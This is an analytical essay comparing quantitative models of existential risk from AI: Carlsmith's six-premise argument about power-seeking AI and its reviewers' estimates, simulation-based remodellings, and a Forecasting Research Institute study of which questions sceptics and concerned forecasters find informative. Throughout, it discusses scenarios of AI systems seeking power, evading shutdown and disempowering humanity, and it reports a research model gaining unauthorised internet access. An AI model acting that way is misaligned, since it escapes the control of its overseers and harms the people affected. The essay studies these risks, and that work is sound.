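Fitting Bostrom's and Goertzel's views into one fault tree can make a disagreement about structure look like a disagreement about a number. Barrett and Baum weren't sure how to connect some of the layers beneath ASI-PATH's six conditions, and they marked two connections in the layers about safe goals "AND/OR?". One connects the safety measures that developers build in before launch with those they take while the AI is improving itself. Either kind might be enough to make the AI's goals safe, or both might be necessary.

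Suppose each kind of safety measure has a 65% chance of failing, independently of the other. If either kind is enough, people fail to give the AI safe goals only when both fail, and the probability of that is 0.42. If both are necessary, the probability that people fail is 0.88. These are close to the 0.4 and 0.9 in the table. Two people could therefore agree about how well every safety measure works and still appear to have the largest disagreement in the model.

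Takeoff speed and timelines don't appear separately in the ranking because neither is one of the six conditions. A fast takeoff would leave people no time to intervene, so containment would be more likely to fail. It would also rule out teaching the AI while it improves, the approach Goertzel favours. Learning the takeoff speed would therefore change two factors. The arrival date could shift the same two factors in opposite directions. Barrett and Baum note that an earlier seed AI might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but would give people less time to work out how to make its goals safe.

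The product also depends on the assumption that an AI with safe goals keeps them. Baum and colleagues note that if values converge, a well-taught AI could drift towards bad values, and a badly taught one towards good values. Goertzel told Shapira that he had a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI with the right design would probably stay compassionate, so he may disagree. If every superintelligence ended up with the same values however it started, and there were a 50% chance that those values were unsafe, the risk with Goertzel's number for containment would be 0.25 instead of 0.10. The goals that people give an AI, first in the table, would then make no difference to the risk.

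## Carlsmith's six-step argument and the models built on it

Unlike Bostrom and Goertzel, the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave their own numbers, mostly for the same six premises, so it is easier to see where they disagree.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 argument is about AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or persuasion.

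| Premise (by 2070) | Short name | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Timelines | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | Incentives | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | Alignment difficulty | 40% |
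| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | High-impact failures | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Disempowerment | 40% |
| The disempowerment drastically reduces how good the future can be | Catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives 5.1%. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. He published only that overall range, so we can't tell which premise he was least sure about.

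Carlsmith raised his overall estimate above 10% in May 2022 but did not publish new probabilities for the premises. Setting the first two premises to 100% would raise the product to only 9.9%, so he probably raised at least one of the other four.

Events up to late 2026 have made the first two premises much more likely. Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful. AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, and the best systems rival leading experts in parts of mathematics and computer security. The third premise has probably become more likely too, because developers may have far less than the 50 years that Carlsmith considered a long time to make progress on alignment. The fourth and fifth are harder to judge. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to come first and prompt a response. Governments now pay more attention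 to AI, but may have less time to respond. The last is largely about values, so events have little bearing on it.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of the argument, and twelve reviewers let it publish theirs. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. All figures below are percentages.

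| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99 | 50 | – | Over 80 | Far below 1 | Far below 0.1 | Under 0.001 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
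| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
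| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | Over 77 |

Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise. The products of their probabilities range from 0.00002% for Thorstad, a philosopher, to 44% for Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, a ratio of about two million. The last column below shows how much each premise contributes to that ratio on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply.

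| Premise | Highest answer ÷ lowest | Kokotajlo ÷ Thorstad | Share of their gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 800 | 750 | 46% |
| Disempowerment | 190 | 190 | 36% |
| High-impact failures | 9 | 3 | 8% |
| Incentives | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Timelines | 3.6 | 1.03 | Under 1% |
| Catastrophe | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Alignment difficulty varies most across reviewers and accounts for most of the gap between the lowest product and Kokotajlo's. Without Thorstad, high-impact failures vary most, by a factor of 9 compared with 5.3 for alignment difficulty, because one anonymous reviewer put them at 10%. Garfinkel's product is then the lowest, about a hundredth of Kokotajlo's, and alignment difficulty still contributes the largest factor to the gap (5), ahead of disempowerment (3.2) and timelines (2.6).

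Thorstad and Garfinkel gave the two lowest estimates of alignment difficulty, and both doubted that seeking power would be useful to AI systems with almost any goal. A funder who relied on the table alone might pay for better alignment techniques, but these two reviewers wanted evidence that the problem would arise.

*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports a different disagreement. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three premises, including alignment difficulty, and lower ones to the last three. Their medians multiply to about 0.2%, roughly a twenty-fifth of his product. The disempowerment premise accounts for a factor of 8 in that difference, more than any other premise. They also put the probability that disempowerment would be a catastrophe at 40%, against his 95%. Carlsmith regards that question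 as substantially ethical, so AI research might not narrow the gap.

Like the surveys, these comparisons measure how much people disagree but don't show how uncertain each person is. Thorstad, for example, might be very confident in his 0.1%.

The answers do allow one kind of personal ranking, because the premise a reviewer thinks least likely matters most if they will learn whether each one holds. On this measure, alignment difficulty comes first for three of the nine reviewers, disempowerment for two, high-impact failures for two, and timelines and incentives for one each. Thorstad and Kokotajlo both put alignment difficulty first, although the overall probabilities they get by multiplying their answers differ by a factor of two million. Kokotajlo's top two are close, with alignment difficulty at 75% and timelines at 77%. The reviewers whose overall probabilities fall between theirs agree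 little on which premise comes first.

### Replacing single numbers with distributions

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, by Martin, Chrisman and Englander, rebuilds the argument in Analytica, software that displays a model as a diagram of linked variables. The work was part of MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk), a project that aimed to evaluate several conflicting models of AI risk side by side. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose a reviewer's. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong. To represent disagreement among reviewers, the model fits a probability distribution to their answers for each premise, draws from all six distributions independently and multiplies the results.

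Froolow, a pseudonymous health economist, used a similar method in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* with answers from a new survey. The 42 respondents, 14 of whom called themselves experts, came from online communities interested in AI risk. They were asked to assume that people eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks, so the survey dropped the step about timelines. It added a step in which nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, because Froolow wanted to estimate the risk from AI that is out of control. Each of the 5,000 simulations picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

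In both models, most results fell well below the product of the central estimates. When Martin and colleagues applied increasing uncertainty to Carlsmith's probabilities, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%. Multiplying the average answers in Froolow's survey gives 18.7%, but the simulations had a geometric mean of 1.6%, and about half were under 3%. A single low probability is enough to make the product small, and a high one elsewhere can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

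Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. But someone deciding whether to pay for protection needs the ordinary average. Extra uncertainty doesn't reduce that average as long as the factors are independent and keep the same averages. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 50% should bet as though it were 26%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Froolow did, would give 12.5%. Martin and colleagues therefore call the apparent fall in risk an illusion. In Froolow's simulations, the ordinary average was perhaps around 15%, because about one in twenty simulations had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow argues more broadly that no single average is a good guide, and that funders should pay to find out whether the risk is high or low.

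Independent draws cause another problem, because they combine one person's answer on alignment with another's on disempowerment. Among the nine Carlsmith reviewers who gave complete answers, people who gave high answers to one premise tended to give high answers to others. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together and then averaging the results gives 11.2%, but multiplying the average answer for each premise gives only 5.6%. Sampling their answers independently would therefore halve the average risk estimate. Froolow acknowledged that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated.

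Martin and colleagues don't rank the inputs. Froolow compared simulations in which the total risk was under 3% with those in which it was over 35%, and looked for the steps whose answers differed most between the two groups. The two that stood out were whether anyone would deliberately order a catastrophe and whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. Froolow set the first aside as a question about misuse and named the second, which the essay calls containment, as the most informative. But in the essay's summary and conclusion, Froolow says the best early way to tell low risk from high is to find out how likely alignment is to be easy, and doesn't explain the difference.

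If we pool the reviewers' answers in the same way, containment comes out slightly ahead. Disempowerment has the largest relative spread, at 0.57, followed by alignment difficulty at 0.52 and high-impact failures at 0.45. This is consistent with the table of ratios, because answers of 0.1% and 15% are very far apart on a logarithmic scale but affect the average of a pool almost equally.

### Adding time

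In a later essay, Froolow kept the survey but changed the structure. Carlsmith's argument leaves out the possibility that somebody solves alignment after the first AGI appears but before it causes a catastrophe. Froolow modeled this as a race between a catastrophe reached through Carlsmith's steps, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster, such as a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian regime. Whichever comes first determines the outcome.

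The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. If the dates were fixed at their medians, alignment would always be solved a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, so when the dates vary, it is sometimes solved in time. Froolow drew the dates at random from the survey and fixed the probabilities of the steps at their averages, so that any change in the result came from the new structure. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that drop was offset by a higher risk from the unrelated disasters, so the total risk fell by less.

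Froolow didn't rank the inputs here either, and couldn't have ranked the steps without varying their probabilities. The essay does test the date AGI is invented, and moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk because researchers have longer to solve alignment first. Timelines therefore matter again, after having no role in the earlier survey model.

### Whether the top question survives the change

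A rough test is to rank the least likely step first. In the survey, that step is disempowerment, at an average of 57%, compared with 73% for alignment difficulty. The race reduces the risk by about a third, equivalent to adding a step with a 68% probability. Disempowerment still ranks first if we count the race as a separate question.

But the new step is also mostly about alignment, specifically whether it is hard from the start and whether people solve it in time. Together these have a probability of about 50%, which would put alignment ahead of disempowerment. Disempowerment would stay ahead, however, if unrelated disasters caused more than about 30% of the reduction.

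Carlsmith's own numbers change order in the opposite direction. In the original argument, alignment difficulty and disempowerment tie as the least likely premises, at 40%. His three-premise version gives 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty, and 20% for everything afterwards, so the combined last step becomes the least likely.

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment therefore rank near the top in every version, but their order depends on how the modeller divides the argument. This is limited evidence of agreement between models, because they all descend from Carlsmith's. Froolow searched two online forums for models of AI risk that set out their steps and gave each a probability, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. Such models seem to have remained scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as still primarily qualitative,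 with uncertainty usually left implicit.

### Objections to multiplying stages

Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is "much too low". He and Kokotajlo both worried about what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so assign too little probability to the later ones. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability.

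Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some events do require many steps. His three-premise version also comes to about 5%, although he admits he was used to thinking in terms of six. Other comparisons suggest that multiplying premises biases the total modestly downward. Respondents to Froolow's survey gave an average of 23% when asked for the total directly, while multiplying their average answers for each step gives 19%. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was 65%, compared with a product of 44%.

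The superforecasters' final median total was 1%, while their median answers to the individual steps multiplied to 0.2%. This gap doesn't establish bias, because a product of medians can differ from the median total even when nobody is biased. In the first round, when 21 superforecasters worked alone, their medians multiplied to 0.9%, which was higher than their median total of 0.3%.

A chain of premises can also miss other routes to the same outcome. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which also multiplies a series of conditional probabilities, names this as one of the method's two main pitfalls. As a test, the paper also applies its framework to 2100 and gets about 41%, so a long chain doesn't always produce a tiny number. Carlsmith accepts that his own total is a lower bound, since people might, for example, build dangerous systems out of curiosity without strong incentives,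 or deploy them by accident. But he would add only a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his premises, and says he would be much less worried if any of the premises turned out to be false.

Soares would reverse the argument. He thinks catastrophe is the default and that several things have to go right for humanity to survive, partly because any one of many developers could cause the disaster. Martin and colleagues answer that people have never survived earlier threats by securing a complete path to safety, and that many experts think we could survive without one again. They recommend treating the choice between the two framings as uncertain, and that choice can also change which question ranks first.

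A workshop on the Analytica model raised a problem that would remain in either framing. Even if alignment is hard, some developers might manage it, so a dangerous system might appear in a world that already has safe ones to help defend against it. The estimates for the later premises have to average over worlds with and without those safe systems. If the two are equally likely, a 40% chance of disempowerment could be the average of 75% without safe systems and 5% with them. Someone who held that view would learn a great deal from finding out whether safe systems will come first, but none of the six premises covers this.

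## What sceptical and concerned forecasters found most informative

In the cases so far, we had to use probabilities people gave for other purposes to infer what they most wanted to learn. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would, and asked both groups to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

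Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks, the two groups read, debated online and summarised each other's views on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

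The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were starting to respond to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Each group could accurately summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

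The sceptical and concerned forecasters are the closest match to the funder's two advisers that anyone has studied in detail. The groups' medians differ by a factor of more than 150, but both groups answered the same questions, and the researchers scored their answers the same way.

Participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas and turned them into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline of about 2030. For each question, participants gave the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if the answer was no. Most participants seem to have treated a yes as a clue to what else had happened by 2030. A new law on AI, for example, might reduce the danger and still be bad news, because governments may have passed it in response to something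 alarming.

### How the study scored a question

The study measured the belief value of information. Suppose p is someone's probability of catastrophe today and q is their probability after learning an answer. The size of the change is:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much a forecaster would gain on average by forecasting q instead of p, if q is right and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. The value of a question is the average change over its two answers:

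value = chance of yes × D(q if yes, p) + chance of no × D(q if no, p)

This average equals the expected reduction in entropy, the measure that Dai and colleagues use in *CruxBench*.

A concerned participant whom the report calls Riley put the risk at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimate of the risk had halved. Riley thought this had a 20% chance of happening and would lower the risk forecast to 15% if it did. Riley must forecast 33.75% if it didn't, so that the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 30%. With logarithms to base 10, the change is 0.0265 for a yes and 0.0014 for a no. The value of the question is 0.2 × 0.0265 + 0.8 × 0.0014, or 0.0064.

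The researchers divided such numbers by the maximum possible value, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. Riley's maximum is 0.265, so the question about alignment researchers has 2.4% of the maximum value. The maximum depends heavily on the starting forecast. It is 0.244 for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly sure of the answer.

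The percentage of the maximum is probably the better measure for comparing the two groups. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic formula partly because they thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw formula still gives the second change almost nine times as much weight as the first, while the percentage of the maximum gives the first about six times as much weight as the second.

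A question is uninformative to a forecaster who would give the same forecast whatever the answer. In data released by the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic called Eve put the risk at 3% and gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in costly and harmful cyberattacks by 2030. Eve's risk forecast would have stayed at 3% whether or not that happened.

### Two lists with little in common

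The table shows the questions that either group ranked near the top, using each group's median value. Two rows show the same question, which participants answered once in about ten minutes and again in about an hour.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Rank, concerned | Rank, sceptics | Share of maximum, concerned | Share of maximum, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output grows by over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 1 | 11 | 8.93% | 0.02% |
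| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2 | Joint last | 2.43% | 0 |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are at declared war for a year | 3 | 12 | 2.04% | Under 0.01% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one hour) | 4 | 8 | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The same question (ten minutes) | 5 | 17 | 1.74% | 0.05% |
| Alignment has a theoretical solution that most people who have studied it accept | 6 | 13 | 1.51% | 0.01% |
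| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 21 | 1 | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters see at least a 90% chance that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Joint last | 2 | 0 | 0.45% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 28 | 3 | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| A developer tries to disable its own costly AI system after it seeks power | 14 | 4 | 0.38% | 0.04% |
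| The US and China join a body for AI safety standards whose leaders understand the danger | 20 | 5 | 0.71% | 0.03% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two sets of top questions as very different. They don't calculate how similar the full rankings are, but their tables contain enough information to do so.

The two top tens share one question, which is whether evaluators will find dangerous autonomous capabilities. Two random rankings of 37 questions would share 2.7 of their top ten on average, and would share one or none about 16% of the time. The overlap is too small to suggest agreement, but not small enough to show that the groups' rankings are opposed. If we rank by share of the maximum instead, the top tens share three questions, but two of these are the repeated question about evaluators. The third is about the body for safety standards.

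The rank correlation over all 37 questions is 0.27, or 0.32 when questions are ranked by share of the maximum. Tied questions each get the average of their ranks. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.27 would occur about one time in nine.

Even this weak correlation comes from the bottom of the lists. Six questions had no value to the median member of either group:

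- whether US growth averages at least 4% a year to 2030
- whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment
- whether AI writes published review articles and popular apps
- whether AI becomes a partisan issue
- whether researchers publish four examples of AI systems adopting goals such as self-preservation because they help with other goals
- whether experts in other fields think that most intelligent agents would adopt such goals.

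Without these six questions, the correlation is −0.01. The groups agreed on some of the questions that weren't worth asking, but their rankings of the rest were unrelated. Some of the six may have been uninformative because of their wording. For example, both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power, but several participants expected researchers to publish four examples easily, regardless of the actual danger.

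### Why the groups want to know different things

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (median probability 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). They disagreed about whether such systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, and whether the systems could kill everyone.

Concerned participants mostly assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI would be able to cause extinction, and their main doubt was whether people could align it first. A widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median forecast to 2%, compared with about 24% if nobody finds one. The median would be 25% whether or not lethal technology progressed.

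Many sceptics thought that killing every human would be extremely hard, so lethal technology ranks second on their list. If top superforecasters came to expect a technology capable of it, the median sceptic's forecast would be 0.75%, compared with 0.19% otherwise. The alignment solution would leave the median sceptic's forecast at 0.10%. Both groups gave the solution the same 5% chance, so they disagree about it only in how they think it would affect the risk.

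Rankings can reverse like this when two forecasters multiply the probabilities of the same steps but are unsure about different ones. Each group's list of most informative questions concerns the step it is unsure about, and alignment difficulty ranks near the top for only one group.

Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This helps explain their interest in elections that an AI has influenced and in systems that developers have had to disable. It also explains why the question about evaluators appears in both top tens. The median sceptic gave evaluators a 1% chance of finding the dangerous capabilities, and the median concerned participant gave them a 25% chance. If evaluators did find them, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants would be less worried, because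 the finding would show that evaluations were working or might lead governments to act.

Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, each group's first choice was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics' second choice also depended on superforecasters' opinions, and a panel chosen by the concerned group was to judge the proposed alignment solution. Participants seem to have thought that people whose reasoning they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, and probably didn't plan simply to copy them. The sceptic called Gus said that alignment researchers thought very differently and hadn't been convincing so far, so a change in their views might not be either.

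Such questions are a poor guide to which research would help, because they leave out what the trusted people would have learned. When we exclude these four questions, the groups' top-ten lists have four questions in common, compared with about three expected by chance, and the rank correlation rises to 0.43. It falls back to 0.18 if we also exclude the six questions that neither group valued. The groups may therefore agree slightly more about events in the world than about whom to believe, but we chose this comparison after seeing the results.

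The lists also differ because the groups disagree about how likely the events are. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' values using the concerned group's probabilities for the events but the sceptics' own reactions to them. The question about evaluators rose from eighth to second on the sceptics' list, and its value increased about 120-fold. The two top tens then shared three questions instead of one, though again two of the three were the same question. Some events could therefore matter a great deal to sceptics even though they don't expect to learn anything from asking about them.

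Timelines and takeoff speed are less prominent in both rankings. Several questions about what AI can do, such as writing bug-free code or solving famous problems in mathematics, had no value to the median sceptic and only moderate value to the median concerned participant. The question closest to a test of takeoff speed, whether an AI would, without being asked, write and deploy software better than itself at writing AI software, ranked seventh for sceptics and twelfth for the concerned group. These results don't show that timelines are unimportant, because the questions were about events before 2030 and someone who expects the danger much later may learn little from them.

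### How much the rankings can bear

The researchers checked the rankings by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top two questions ranked high in almost every draw, but the order below them was less stable. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in only about three quarters of draws, and most of the sceptics' other rankings could easily be due to which 11 people took part.

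Three pairs of nearly identical questions provide another check. In each pair, participants answered one version in ten minutes and the other in an hour:

| Question | Ranks, concerned | Ranks, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities | 5 and 4 | 17 and 8 |
| The US adopts at least four (or five) of 12 proposed AI policies | Joint 9 and 16 | 19 and 6 |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | Joint 18 and 17 | 15 and 9 |

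Three questions appear twice in the list of 37. In the sceptics' ranking, the two copies are about nine places apart on average. Two random places would be about 13 apart, so the sceptics' ranking is not much more consistent than a random one. We therefore shouldn't expect it to match another group's closely, and a weak correlation between the groups doesn't prove that they have different priorities. In the concerned group's ranking, the copies are about three places apart on average, so that ranking looks more reliable. Merging each pair leaves 34 questions, and the groups' top tens then have two in common, still fewer than the 2.9 we would expect by chance.

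More time could also change whether participants raised or lowered their forecasts. In the ten-minute version of the question about disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37% if the answer were yes. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, lower than most of the group's starting estimates. One concerned participant said 90% and another said 6%.

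The sceptics' medians leave out even more. The median sceptic's value was zero for 17 of the 37 questions, so those questions are tied. The sceptics' starting forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, so the median sceptic by raw value can be very different from the median sceptic by share of the maximum. For the question about evaluators, the median sceptic by raw value was Flint, who saw a 1% chance of a yes and would go from 1.1% to 1.3% after one. The question's value to Flint was about 0.003% of Flint's maximum, but the sceptics' median share for it was 0.90%, about 300 times as much.

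Low forecasts limit how much a sceptic can expect to learn. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be higher than 0.1%. A sceptic can still rank the questions, but the differences between them are tiny, and careless answers can easily hide them.

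Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. For the median concerned participant, the best question with a 2030 deadline had 5.3% of the maximum value, while the best for the group as a whole had 2.4%. Among sceptics, the figures were 9.5% and 1.2%. Many people therefore had a favourite question that most of their own side found much less useful. The top question on the concerned list was about explosive economic growth. Six concerned participants thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely, since it might mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while the other five thought it would make catastrophe more likely. The growth question has a deadline 40 years later than the rest, which gives it more chance to be informative, but removing it doesn't change the overlap between the two groups' top tens.

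The study asked about one event at a time. Participants might have learned much more from a combination, such as an AI that evades shutdown after researchers have announced a solution to alignment. We also can't tell how much the questions overlap. Evaluators are more likely to find dangerous capabilities if AI is improving itself, so someone who knows the answer to one of these questions may learn little from the other.

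People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the study because governments had begun to take the problem seriously. Finally, the rankings apply only to the study's definition of catastrophe. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, whose probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with that view could rank the questions differently for each outcome.

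### Questions that would narrow the gap

A question can be informative to both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers therefore used a separate measure, which they call the value of discrimination. It is the distance between two people's forecasts today minus the distance they should expect after the answer. Distance is the sum of what each person would gain by switching to the other's forecast if the other was right. For the expected distance, the researchers weighted the two possible answers using the geometric mean of the two people's odds for the event, which is a compromise between their probabilities. A positive result means the answer should bring them closer together.

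The researchers calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. One of the two versions of the question about evaluators was the most useful question for 49 pairs, and no other question was the most useful for more than seven.

Even so, learning whether evaluators find the dangerous capabilities would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant, put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if evaluators find the capabilities and down to 19.4% if they don't. Blake would stay at about 0.2% either way, so the gap would narrow only if evaluators don't find them.

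Yael gives a yes a 31.5% chance. At that probability, Yael's two possible forecasts average 22.9%, so Yael expects no change on average. The calculation uses a compromise probability of 22%, which is lower because Blake thinks a yes is less likely. The gap between their forecasts is expected to shrink by about one percentage point, entirely because the calculation assumes that Yael is somewhat too pessimistic about the event.

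The next most useful question by this measure was whether the computing power needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall 100-fold within a month. Both groups saw such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself, which makes it relevant to takeoff speed. The question ranked only 20th for sceptics and 29th for the concerned group by ordinary value, so a funder who looked only for questions near the top of both lists would have missed it.

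Other questions would widen the disagreement. If alignment researchers don't halve their estimates by 2030, Riley would go up from 30% to about 34%, while Claire, a sceptic, would stay at one in a billion. Both think this result is more likely than a halving, so the 2030 question the concerned group found most informative should also widen the disagreement most.

Short-term evidence may do so little to narrow the disagreement partly because the sides differ mainly over what will happen later and why. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern among podcast guests, and they note that the 2023 collaboration also suggests the disagreement comes from different models of the future rather than different moral values.

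Different timelines could explain much of the disagreement, even though the 2030 milestones ranked low. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The concerned group's median probability of such an outcome within the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

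### What had been settled by December 2026

One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any remaining problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or any remaining Millennium Prize problem. It now looks settled, because in November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The exact wording also requires a panel to agree that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

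The sceptics gave a spectacular achievement in mathematics a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%, so it should have surprised both. But the question ranked only 15th for informativeness in the concerned group and had no informational value to the median sceptic. The concerned group's median risk forecast was 20% if the achievement happened and 24% if it didn't, so the achievement would, if anything, slightly reduce their concern.

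The answer is less clear for the coding question, which was whether AI could "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines. AI agents now handle programs far larger than that. The engineer Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), describes using Claude to translate about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. But a large working program can still contain bugs, and one success doesn't establish reliability. The median concerned participant would forecast 25% if the answer were yes and 16% if it were no, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast.

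Evidence of dangerous capabilities has also grown, but that question is strictly worded. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project must conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This shows great hacking skill but doesn't meet all three conditions.

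The sceptics' fourth-ranked question is harder to judge. It asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it did something on a list of power-seeking behaviours, such as getting round its developers' attempts to restrict it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. A judge would have to decide whether a temporary pause counts as disabling the system, and whether gaining access in that way was on the list. The concerned group had put the chance of a yes at 30%, and the sceptics had put it at 5%.

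The questions whose answers have become clearest are mostly ones that neither side expected to learn much from. The institute has continued to publish on the collaboration, including *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### Questions from experts that sceptics found useful

The same institute also tested whether people with one view of the risk can supply questions that people with another view find informative. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000. They then asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that forecast substantially. Each event could depend on an earlier one,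 so the answers formed a branching tree.

The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecasts. To test whether the interviews had been useful, the researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

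| Source | Question | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
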